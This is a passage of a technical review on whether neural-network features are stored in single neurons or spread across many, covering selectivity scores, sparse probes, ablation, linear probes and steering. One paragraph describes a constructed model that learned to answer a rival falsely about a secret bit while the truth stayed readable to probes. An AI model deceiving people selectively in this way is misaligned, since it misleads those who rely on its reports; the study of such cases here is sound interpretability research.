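A feature might also have no direction of its own. For example, a neuron's activation a could be 1 for French text, 2 for German and 0 otherwise. The next layer can detect French by calculating ReLU(a) − 2·ReLU(a − 1), which is 1 for French and 0 otherwise. But this takes two neurons, whereas a feature with its own direction can be read with a single weighted sum. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues suspect that such codes are generally inefficient.

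In the extreme case, no single neuron represents a feature in any useful sense. A layer could give each of 1,000 names a random pattern over ten on-off neurons, and later layers could use the whole pattern to look up facts about that person. Each neuron would be on for about 500 names with nothing in common. Theorists have constructed networks that memorise data in roughly this way, but these often need weights so precise that ordinary training is unlikely to find them. If each name counts as a feature, one could also call this an extreme form of superposition.

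### What the toy model leaves open

The toy model proves that training can produce superposition, but it doesn't show how much of it a language model has, because that depends on facts about real features that nobody had measured in 2022. Elhage and colleagues chose how many features there were, how often each was active and how much each one mattered, and they trained the model to reproduce all of them. A language model is trained to predict the next token. Their paper left open how many features that requires, how rare those features are, and whether superposition would disappear in large enough models.

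Many of the toy results also describe the best solution rather than a typical one. For the small networks with ReLU in the hidden layer, the researchers trained 1,000 models per setting and showed the one with the lowest loss. Developers can't train a large language model that many times, and a single run may end in a code that mixes features more than the best one does, or mixes them differently.

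Some observations of larger networks fit the theory. In InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers, where features such as floppy ears are rarer than the simple edges that early layers detect. But later layers also compute more complicated things, so other causes of polysemantic neurons could produce the same trend. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition, and the mixture of single-feature and polysemantic neurons, to carry over to real networks, but they were much less sure that the geometric patterns would.

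### Small networks with room to spare

Four years before the toy model, Gale and colleagues varied training conditions to see when local codes appear. Their networks had one hidden layer and learned to sort strings of 500 bits into ten classes. The strings in a class shared a block of ones and were otherwise random. The researchers counted a neuron as a local code if its activations for one class did not overlap with its activations for the other nine.

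Usually between 0 and 10% of the hidden neurons passed. Superposition is unlikely to explain the low number, since a layer with 500 neurons has ample room for ten classes. The output patterns may have contributed to this, because each class had a 50-bit pattern with half the bits on, so a neuron that responded to several classes could be directly useful for one output bit. But when the researchers gave each class its own output unit, the hidden layer contained even fewer local codes. They suggest that a network needs only a few local codes, and adds hardly any to the hidden layer if the output already provides them.

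Local codes also depended on the classes having something in common. Fewer local codes appeared as the researchers switched more random bits of the shared block to zero, and none appeared when they switched about 40% of the bits.

Dropout had a less regular effect:

| Share of neurons switched off | Average number of local codes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18.4 |
| 20% | 16.1 |
| 50% | 20.7 |
| 70% | 34.5 |
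| 90% | 73.8 |

Heavy dropout clearly increased the number of local codes, as we would expect if duplicate local codes protect against noise. But Gale and colleagues say developers generally use 20 to 50% dropout, and in that range the average hardly changed. Large language models differ from these networks in almost every respect, so the numbers don't apply to them. The experiment does show that spare neurons alone are not enough to produce local codes.

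### Forcing most weights to zero

More recently, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in the network. With so few nonzero weights, each neuron could read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so spreading a concept over many units would have used up scarce connections. The sparse weights also give the residual stream a privileged basis, since rotating it would turn matrices that are mostly zeros into matrices with hardly any zeros.

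To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed every other unit at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss. Deleting the circuit and keeping everything else severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

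The circuit for quotation marks contains one unit that detects an opening quotation mark of either kind and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. Each unit has a plain meaning, although the second represents two alternatives by its sign. Some units kept their meaning across all the training data, but others also responded to things outside the task. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units. Gao and colleagues think a little superposition within small groups of units might simply be advantageous.

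Findings from sparse models may also apply to dense ones. One circuit in a sparse model detected nested lists by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. It did, both in the sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found a clearer difference between sparse and dense models at the level of single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models had a meaning of their own, far more than in dense models.

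With the total number of weights held fixed, setting more of them to zero gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights had both smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of comparable ability, and think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

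Much of the extra computation in that figure comes from the hardware rather than from local codes themselves, because graphics processors handle full blocks of numbers far faster than scattered ones. Other kinds of sparsity suit the hardware better. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, run only a few of their blocks of neurons for each token. Elhage and colleagues predicted that these models would contain less superposition, and *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found their neurons less polysemantic than those of dense models. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (2026) takes the idea further by shrinking each expert to a single neuron, removing its nonlinearity and selecting a tiny fraction of the neurons for each token. At several levels of theoretical computation, these models predicted text better than ordinary transformers using the same amount. In a small case study, the researchers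 could interpret the circuits without training a dictionary. Some of the interpretable units were clusters of neurons with related meanings, so even this design did not give every feature its own neuron.

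## How can one measure whether a given feature is local?

To find a local code, researchers usually test each neuron separately and keep the one that tracks the feature best. Whether this works depends on how many neurons share the feature.

Suppose a feature raises the activations of k neurons. Each activation also varies for unrelated reasons, which we model as independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Let the feature's total strength, the length of the vector formed by the k shifts, be 4. If the neurons share the feature evenly, each one shifts by 4/√k.

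A common score for a neuron is its AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the probability that a random input with the feature activates the neuron more strongly than a random input without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In this example, the feature shifts each of k neurons by 4/√k, and each neuron has independent noise with standard deviation 1. One neuron therefore has an AUC of Φ(4/√(2k)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The sum of all k neurons shifts by 4√k, but its noise grows only to √k, so the sum shifts by 4 standard deviations for any k.

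| Neurons sharing the feature | Shift per neuron | AUC of one neuron | AUC of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.998 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.998 |

When 100 neurons share the feature, the layer represents it as clearly as one dedicated neuron could, but each neuron ranks an input with the feature above one without it only 61% of the time (an AUC of 0.61). In a test set with 100 examples of each kind, most of these neurons score below the highest-scoring of 10,000 irrelevant neurons, which reaches an AUC of about 0.66 by chance. With 10,000 examples of each kind, the neurons that carry the feature would stand out, but none would be a usable detector. Searching neurons one at a time can therefore miss a feature that the layer represents clearly.

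Some searches do find a single neuron that matches a feature. Arora and colleagues list a neuron in layer 14 of a language model whose negative activations pick out the concept "size" with an AUC of 1.000.

### What selectivity scores leave out

AUC is one of many selectivity scores, and they can disagree badly about the same neuron. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) used an index borrowed from neuroscience:

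selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class of images that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the others. According to the paper, a neuron that carries a little information about every class gets a low score. The index can also overstate how selective a neuron is. Suppose a neuron reaches an activation of 10 on one in ten butterfly pictures and on one in 200 other pictures, and zero on the rest. Its averages are 1 and 0.05, which gives a selectivity of 0.9, although it doesn't respond to 90% of the butterfly pictures.

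Something close to this happens in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several scores to thousands of its units. One unit looked like a detector for monarch butterflies:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Monarchs among the 60 images that activate it most | 59 |
| Selectivity index | 0.92 |
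| Best hit rate minus false-alarm rate at any threshold | 0.82 |
| Share of all 1,241 monarch images that reach the top 60 | 5% |
| Monarch images that leave it at exactly zero | 72 |

Under an earlier standard, which required 75% of the top images to show the same thing, this unit was an object detector, but Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet has none in its hidden layers. They report that more than 99% of the images above the unit's best threshold show something other than monarchs. This measure is harsh because monarchs make up only 0.17% of the images. If a unit responded to 95% of the monarchs and only 5% of everything else, 97% of the images it responded to would still not be monarchs. But the butterflies the unit misses are a real problem for calling it a butterfly neuron. It more likely responds to some visual property that monarchs often have, and that property might itself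 have a local code.

A score also depends on which concepts researchers list. Knauer and Rodner (2026, *In Search of Grandmother Cells*) used medical diagnoses as concepts to study TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. For each unit and concept, they calculated a "surprisal", which is high if few other units carry as much information about the concept. A unit's selectivity is its surprisal for one concept divided by its total surprisal over all concepts. The most selective unit scored 0.73, and the most promising unit-concept pair was statistically significant in two of four prediction tasks.

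Each unrelated concept adds an average of 1 to the total, so a unit with a surprisal of 6 for its own concept has a selectivity of about 0.6 if the list contains four unrelated concepts and about 0.23 if it contains twenty. Knauer and Rodner warn that shorter lists tend to give higher scores. They also measured entries of each layer's output embedding rather than neurons in an MLP block, so their result provides little evidence about the places where we most expect local codes.

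In other studies, researchers fix the number of selective neurons in advance. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) measures how often each neuron is active in each programming language and looks for neurons whose activity is concentrated in one or two. It then selects the same number of neurons for each language to make the languages comparable. These neurons are useful candidates for further tests, but their number is not evidence of how many neurons a language needs.

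### Why top examples flatter a neuron

The quickest way to interpret a neuron is to read the inputs that activate it most. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 10 for one feature and about 5 for each of twenty others, and all 21 features are equally common. In a large dataset, its top 20 examples will all show the first feature, which accounts for only one in 21 of the neuron's activations.

The examples that activate a neuron most strongly can be misleading. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a 70-million-parameter language model that responds to many unrelated phrases. In a run over 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's top 20 examples were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those examples would have concluded that the neuron detects a piece of German spelling.

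Reading examples from the whole range of activations, as Bricken and colleagues did, is a partial remedy. Researchers can also sort a neuron's strong activations into clusters, which often correspond to coherent concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that a small set of other neurons active at the same time could identify each cluster. If so, a feature could have a sparse code over several neurons even though each one, viewed alone, appears to respond to a mix of concepts.

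*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents a method that converts a neuron's weights into one score per token in the model's vocabulary, without requiring a choice of inputs. Neurons with a single coherent concept tend to have a few extreme scores and many small ones, so their kurtosis is high. The method uses this pattern to split neurons that mix concepts into separate directions. In two language models, removing one direction could disable one of a neuron's concepts and leave the rest. The method measures how close a neuron is to having a single concept, but even neurons with only one concept can share a feature, as the two sentiment neurons did.

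### Is the selectivity more than chance?

Untrained networks also contain selective neurons. In *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (2019), about a third of the cells in simulated random networks were significantly selective for a stimulus category. Their AUCs differed from the chance level of 0.5 by only 0.04 on average, about the same as in the first table for a feature shared by 1,000 neurons. A local code requires a strong signal, so a significance test isn't enough to show that a feature is local.

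*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) builds such baselines into its measurement. It looks for neurons that respond to elements of the Python language in OpenCoder-1.5B, a code model with 147,456 neurons. For the `for` loop, one set of generated prompts contains loops and another contains the word "for" in other roles, such as in a comment. Wilam subtracts a neuron's average activation on the second set from its average on the first, then divides the difference by the neuron's usual variation on ordinary code. Without the subtraction, a neuron that responds to the word "for" in any role would look like a loop neuron.

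Wilam then generates all the prompts again and checks whether the same neurons rank highest. At the first trained checkpoint, the top 5% of neurons in the two rounds overlapped by 0.84, compared with 0.05 expected for random sets. In an untrained copy of the network the overlap was 0.28, still well above chance, so a repeatable list of selective neurons need not reflect anything the network has learned. Shuffling the labels removed most of the effect, as expected. The choice of baseline also matters, since coarser definitions of a neuron's "usual variation" gave lists that overlapped with the originals by only 0.73 to 0.87.

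These checks make the list of neurons more trustworthy, but it always contains 7,373 of them because Wilam fixed the cutoff at 5%. Many are also on the lists for other Python elements. We need a different test to find out whether one neuron would have been enough.

### How many neurons a probe needs

Gurnee and colleagues measure this with k-sparse probes. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, but a k-sparse probe can give nonzero weight to at most k of them. By lowering k step by step and retraining the probe, we can see how accuracy depends on the number of neurons. For the feature in the opening example, ideal probes would have these AUCs:

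| Neurons sharing the feature | Probe uses 1 | Probe uses 4 | Probe uses 16 | Probe uses 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 16 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.998 |

A flat curve suggests a local code, while a rising one suggests that several neurons contribute. Choosing the neurons is hard because the number of possible groups grows quickly with the group size, k. Gurnee and colleagues either started with many neurons and repeatedly dropped those with the smallest weights or, for small k, used an algorithm that provably finds the best group.

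Researchers tested more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all small by the standards of 2026. In the middle layers, single neurons picked out broad contexts such as French text. One neuron was active on the word "return" only in code written in Go. In the early layers, by contrast, three neurons each responded to "social security" and to many other phrases, but the sum of their activations separated that phrase almost perfectly from everything else tested. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, although the number hardly changed for some features, such as parts of speech.

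A curve can also rise when the features are local but the researcher's concept is spread across several of them, as with "red" in Thorpe's local code. A model might have separate neurons for footballers, hockey players and other athletes, so that a probe for "athlete" needs all of them. Or it might represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron each for "living", "female" and "soccer". Gurnee and colleagues suggest detecting the first case by checking which neurons are active together, since only one of the athlete neurons should respond to a given person, but this doesn't help with the second case.

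The opening calculation also assumed that the noise in different neurons is independent. Suppose instead that neuron 1 carries the feature plus some noise, while neuron 2 carries only the same noise. A probe that subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1 recovers the feature perfectly and beats any probe with one neuron, even though neuron 2 does not respond to the feature. So the number of neurons needed to read a feature can be larger than the number that carry it.

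Redundancy makes a feature look more local than it is. If ten neurons carry identical copies of a feature, a probe using one of them does as well as a probe using all ten, and the search misses the other nine. Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the chosen neurons and repeating the search to find the rest.

The choice of labelled examples also affects the measurement. One neuron detected titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95 (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected). Yet titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations, because it also responded to section headings, which were too rare among the random comparison tokens to affect the score much.

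### Comparing neurons with other directions

We can test whether a feature is local by checking whether a single neuron detects it better than other directions in the same layer do. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, made this comparison for image classifiers. They collected images labeled with 1,197 concepts, many of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they highlighted the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5%. They then divided the area where these regions overlapped a concept by the total area covered by either. They counted a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio was above 0.04.

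Next they rotated the activation vectors of a 256-unit layer in AlexNet at random, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of the old units. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotation removed no information. When they retrained the later layers, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

This is strong evidence that the unit axes in that layer are special, contrary to earlier reports that random directions were just as interpretable, but much weaker evidence for pure local codes. A threshold of 0.04 is low, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their area. Gale and colleagues examined three units with the highest scores for "bus" in newer networks, and none met the older 75% standard. Top examples were again misleading in the rotated layer, where the best direction for "head"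 looked very consistent in its top images but matched heads less well over the whole dataset.

Gurnee and colleagues found a similar advantage for neurons in language models. The best 50 neurons in a layer detected compound words such as "social security" better than the best 50 directions from a random basis did.

Random directions are a weak baseline for judging neurons, because a feature that uses three neurons lies along one particular direction, which a random rotation will almost never match. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, therefore compared neurons with directions chosen to fit the data. They grouped the activation vectors of an image classifier into clusters and took one direction per cluster. They then used an automated measure of visual similarity to score each neuron and direction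 by how alike the five images that activated it most were. The 256 cluster directions scored higher than the 256 neurons, and kept an advantage in a separate test that used less extreme activations.

This result is compatible with Zhou and colleagues', since neurons can do better than random directions but worse than well-chosen ones. The comparison itself favours the clusters, though, because clustering groups images that produce similar activations, which often look alike, and the score rewards directions whose top images look alike. Klindt and colleagues found a similar gap in untrained networks, so at least part of it does not come from learned features.

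They also tested pairs of neurons by adding their activations. Most pairs scored lower than the better of their two neurons alone, but a good fraction scored higher, and neurons that were already interpretable gained least. We would expect this if some features had their own neuron and others were shared across neurons. However, 256 neurons form 32,640 pairs, so some will score higher by luck.

### Codes that exist only in combinations

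All the tests so far add up activations, with or without weights, so they fail when the information lies only in the combination of neurons' states, as in Thorpe's highly distributed code. In a two-neuron example, the output is 1 when the neurons are in the same state and −1 when they differ. Each neuron alone has an AUC of 0.5, and no weighted sum of the two can separate the cases.

Activation spectroscopy, the method that Reing and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks for such combinations. It reduces each neuron i to xᵢ = 1 (on) or xᵢ = −1 (off) and writes the network's output as a sum over all groups S of neurons:

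f(x) = Σ c(S) · (product of xᵢ over the neurons in S).

The coefficient c(S) measures how closely the output follows the product of the neurons in group S. In the example f = x₁x₂, the pair has a coefficient of 1 and each single neuron has a coefficient of 0. There are too many groups to check one by one, so the method estimates the combined weight of families of groups and discards a family if its total is too small.

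The measure must also account for redundancy. If neurons 3 and 4 always agree, x₃x₄ is always 1, and adding both to a group leaves its coefficient unchanged, so a simple relationship would look like a complicated one. Reing and colleagues therefore leave out any neuron made redundant by those already in the group. In a classifier of handwritten digits, they found that stronger dropout during training led to smaller groups and more redundant neurons. This fits the localist argument that noise encourages duplicate local codes.

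A large coefficient for a pair still doesn't prove that the pair stores one feature, because the method measures which neurons the output uses together, not how the layer stores a feature. Suppose neuron 1 detects "red", neuron 2 detects "square", and the output f is 1 for red squares and 0 otherwise. Then f = (1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂)/4, and the pair has a coefficient of 1/4 although both features are local.

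Reducing neurons to on and off can also discard information about how strongly they are active. Reing and colleagues checked that every on-off pattern in their experiments belonged to only one activation vector. But in a layer with hundreds of neurons, almost every input may have its own pattern, so the check is weak evidence that the reduction preserves this information.

Other methods look for groups of neurons without testing whether the groups need to be large. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025), for example, breaks MLP activations down into sparse combinations of neurons. The method requires these combinations to be sparse, so their small size is not evidence that the network's own code is sparse.

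### Does the network use the neuron?

A neuron can track a feature perfectly without affecting the network's output. If all its outgoing weights were zero, its AUC would stay the same, but its activation would have no effect on later layers. Researchers test whether the network uses a neuron by ablating it, which means setting its activation to zero or to its average, and measuring how the output changes.

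Removing neurons one at a time can understate their usefulness. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), a review, describes experiments from 2018 in which removing highly selective units one at a time did no more damage than removing unselective ones. When another group removed many units together, selectivity appeared mildly beneficial. The review attributes the difference to redundancy. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1 when a feature is present, and a later neuron responds if their sum is at least 1. Removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless, but removing both stops the later neuron from responding to the feature.

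Small effects from removing a neuron are hard to interpret. When Gurnee and colleagues removed a single French neuron from their smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, the model's loss on French text rose by 8%. In the largest model, with about 524,000 neurons, removing a French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The larger model may have other neurons that carry the same information, or it may divide French into finer features. We can't tell which from the small effect alone, and the neuron could still be a clean detector.

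Changing several neurons can also have less effect than changing one. Reing and colleagues tested a sentiment classifier by switching off active neurons and setting inactive ones to their average activation. For one sentence about a horror film podcast, changing neuron 700 altered the predicted sentiment, but changing neurons 436, 700 and 744 together did not, because the changes to 436 and 744 cancelled the effect of changing 700. Such differences between single-neuron and group results occurred in about 1% of cases.

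Ablation is also limited because removing a neuron after training only shows how the network performs without a part it learned to rely on. A network trained without that neuron might do just as well. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) addressed this by changing how selective units became during training, and showed that networks do not need to learn class-selective units to perform well.

Ablations also need a baseline, because removing almost any large set of neurons does some harm. Wilam compared the neurons selected for each Python element with 200 random sets of the same size. For 14 of 16 elements, removing the selected neurons from the model at the end of its main training raised the loss more than removing the random sets did on average. The median difference was 0.40 nats, so the model gave the correct token about two thirds of the probability it did after a random removal.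 The selected neurons therefore matter as a group, but removing 7,373 neurons at once cannot show how many of them the feature needs.

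## If a feature is a direction, what can a probe for it establish?

The tests described so far start from neurons and look for what each one responds to. A linear probe starts from a feature and learns a weight for every neuron in the layer at once. It calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b)),

where a is the activation vector, w is a list of weights, w·a is the weighted sum of the activations, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the feature is present. Training leaves the network alone and adjusts only w and b, so that p comes out high for labelled examples with the feature and low for examples without it. This procedure is called logistic regression. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy or AUC on held-out examples, which played no part in the training. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the idea to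 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the hidden layers of two image networks.

Probes are well suited to features spread across many neurons because they learn how much weight to give each neuron. In the earlier example of a feature shared evenly by 100 neurons, a probe trained on enough examples will learn weights close to the sum that detects the feature. Probes also work on the residual stream. But a good score doesn't show whether a feature is local, because a probe can do equally well whether the feature lies along one neuron's axis or at an angle to all of them. Distinguishing these cases requires a restricted probe, such as a k-sparse probe.

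The drawback of a probe is that someone has to name the feature and label examples of it first. Sharkey and colleagues call this approach concept-based interpretability and contrast it with reverse engineering, which takes the network apart first and then works out what the parts do. They mention a small transformer that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic) using Fourier transforms. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect, so nobody would have labelled examples of it beforehand.

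### Memorising instead of reading

A line can separate three points in a plane however we label them, as long as the points don't all lie on one line. With four points this can fail, for example if opposite corners of a square share a label. In d dimensions the limit is d + 1 points. To see why, suppose we want a linear probe to output +1 for every example with the feature and −1 for every example without it. Each example gives one linear equation, and the probe has d + 1 adjustable numbers, the d weights and the constant. The equations always have a solution if there are at most d + 1 examples in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on).

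A probe can therefore fit 300 examples in 4,096 dimensions perfectly even if we assign the labels by tossing a coin. With 8,194 examples, half of all possible labellings are still separable. Perfect training accuracy thus means very little, but the held-out test detects this kind of fitting, because a probe trained on random labels gets only about half of the new examples right.

The held-out test is less protective when the new examples repeat the old ones, as words do in any text. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, dealt with this by training a second probe on meaningless labels. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo, a language model of 2018. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. If "dog" has tag 17 in the training text, it also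 has tag 17 in the test text, so a probe can pass the held-out test by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity, which has nothing to do with the selectivity of neurons:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

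The larger probe is 0.1 points better at the real task but can memorise nearly any tagging of the vocabulary, so its score is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the control showed that they were more selective on the second, perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to recognise the word itself.

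A control task has to preserve the shortcut that the researcher suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well from position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

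### Correlated properties

Controls for memorisation don't help if the labels correlate with another property of the text. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found such a case in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A probe trained on this dataset responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it on ordinary text.

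Truth is harder to isolate. Some early truth probes failed on statements containing the word "not", and Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest that such probes may detect other properties that accompany truth in the training data. One such property could be the close association between words like "Paris" and "France", which accompanies truth in "Paris is in France" but falsehood in "Paris is not in France". In the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, the probability assigned to a statement about a city had a correlation of 0.85 with its truth, but for negated statements the correlation was −0.63. Adding negated statements to the training data breaks this correlation, and they found that probes trained this way generalised better.

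In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) constructed a case in which a model learned to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained there could be tracking either. On conversations with rivals, that probe's AUC for the true bit was 0.006, which means it ranked the cases almost perfectly in reverse, not that the model had hidden the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, which shows that the true bit was still readable. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so the improvement may not come entirely from separating the true bit from the expected answer.

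These problems appear when the data change. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports probes trained on 28 of 29 datasets and tested on the one left out. The best design had an average AUC of 0.918, compared with 0.998 on familiar data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes performed poorly on long inputs and conversations of several turns. A probe can fail in such cases even if the activations still contain the information. According to *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), probes for the correctness of a model's answers failed on new kinds of data because the relationship between correctness and the activations had changed, but fresh probes trained on those data did well.

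Changing the model can hurt a probe's performance less than changing the text. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUC on two successors of the model they were trained on, although the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. The cosine of 35 degrees is 0.82, so the old weights were still mostly aligned with the new direction. But on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

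### Present but unused

A probe with a perfect score, like a neuron with a perfect AUC, may detect information that the network never uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by ablating it, just as they ablate neurons. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed a truth probe's direction from the residual stream at one layer, which changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements, so the direction did matter. The paper also removed small sets of entries from a learned dictionary. Removing the 16 entries best aligned with the probe changed the behaviour in 6.8% of cases, whereas removing 16 entries to which the output was also sensitive changed it in 12.1%. Similarity to a good probe was therefore a poor guide to an entry's importance.

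Redundancy can hide a direction's importance, as it can a neuron's, and *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that ablating a single direction does not test necessity.

### Reading and writing directions

A probe's largest weights do not reliably show which neurons store a feature. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, using an example with two channels of a brain recording. We can treat the channels as two neurons, with activations measured relative to their averages. The mean activations are (1.5, 0) when the feature is present and (−1.5, 0) when it is absent. The difference, δ = (3, 0), lies entirely in neuron 1, so the network writes the feature along (1, 0), which is a local code.

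Both neurons also vary for unrelated reasons. The variance of this noise is 1.02 in neuron 1 and 0.15 in neuron 2, and their covariance is −0.30, which means that neuron 2 tends to be low when noise pushes neuron 1 up. In matrix form:

Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15].

The feature shifts a probe's score by w·δ, and the noise gives the score a variance of wᵀΣw. The best weights make the shift as large as possible relative to the noise, so they maximise (w·δ)² / wᵀΣw. Setting the derivative to zero shows that Σw must be proportional to δ, and hence

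w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ,

which here is proportional to (1, 2). To check, Σ times (1, 2) is (1.02 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (0.42, 0), which points along δ.

| Probe weights | Shift caused by the feature | Standard deviation of the noise | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1.01 | 0.982 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.39 | 0.5 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 0.65 | 0.999 |

Neuron 2 carries no information about the feature, but the probe gives it twice the weight of neuron 1 because it helps cancel the noise they share, as in the earlier two-neuron case. Someone who read the weights as a measure of how strongly each neuron encodes the feature would wrongly conclude that the code is non-local and that neuron 2 matters more.

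The check also leads to the remedy that Haufe and colleagues recommend, which is to multiply a linear probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations. This converts the reading direction into the writing direction. The two directions are the same if the noise is equally strong in all neurons and uncorrelated between them, which is rarely true of real recordings. The writing direction can be estimated more simply by subtracting the average activation vector without the feature from the average with it. This difference ignores the noise, but it includes every other property that differs between the two groups, such as the full stops in the ChatGPT texts.

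### Steering with a probe's weights

Steering means adding a vector to the activations so that the network behaves as if a feature were present. In the two-neuron example, adding (0.6, 1.2) raises the best probe's score by 0.6 + 2 × 1.2 = 3, as much as the real feature does. But neuron 1 moves by only 0.6, a fifth of the real shift, while neuron 2, which the real feature doesn't move, shifts by three standard deviations. A later layer that reads the feature from neuron 1 will hardly be affected.

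Marks and Tegmark scaled their steering vectors in the same way and tried to make models treat false statements as true, and the reverse. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model responds as it would to a real statement of the other kind. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, with directions learned from statements about cities, the logistic regression weights scored 0.13 and 0.19, while the mean difference scored 0.77 and 0.90. The two probes classified the test statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap was much smaller, with scores of 0.55 and 0.99 for the logistic regression weights and 0.58 and 0.89 for the mean difference.

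Sadeghi and Becker (2026) made a stricter comparison in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They tested a series of directions from a noise-cancelling probe to the mean difference, adjusting the strength of each so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. Across three models, two concepts and ten depths, the best probe differed from the best steering direction in 59 of 60 combinations. In the main experiments, the best probe for truthfulness had only 21 to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect, but the best probe for sentiment steered about as well as the mean difference. The mean difference was the worse detector in every case, with AUCs of 0.60 to 0.89, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the best probes.

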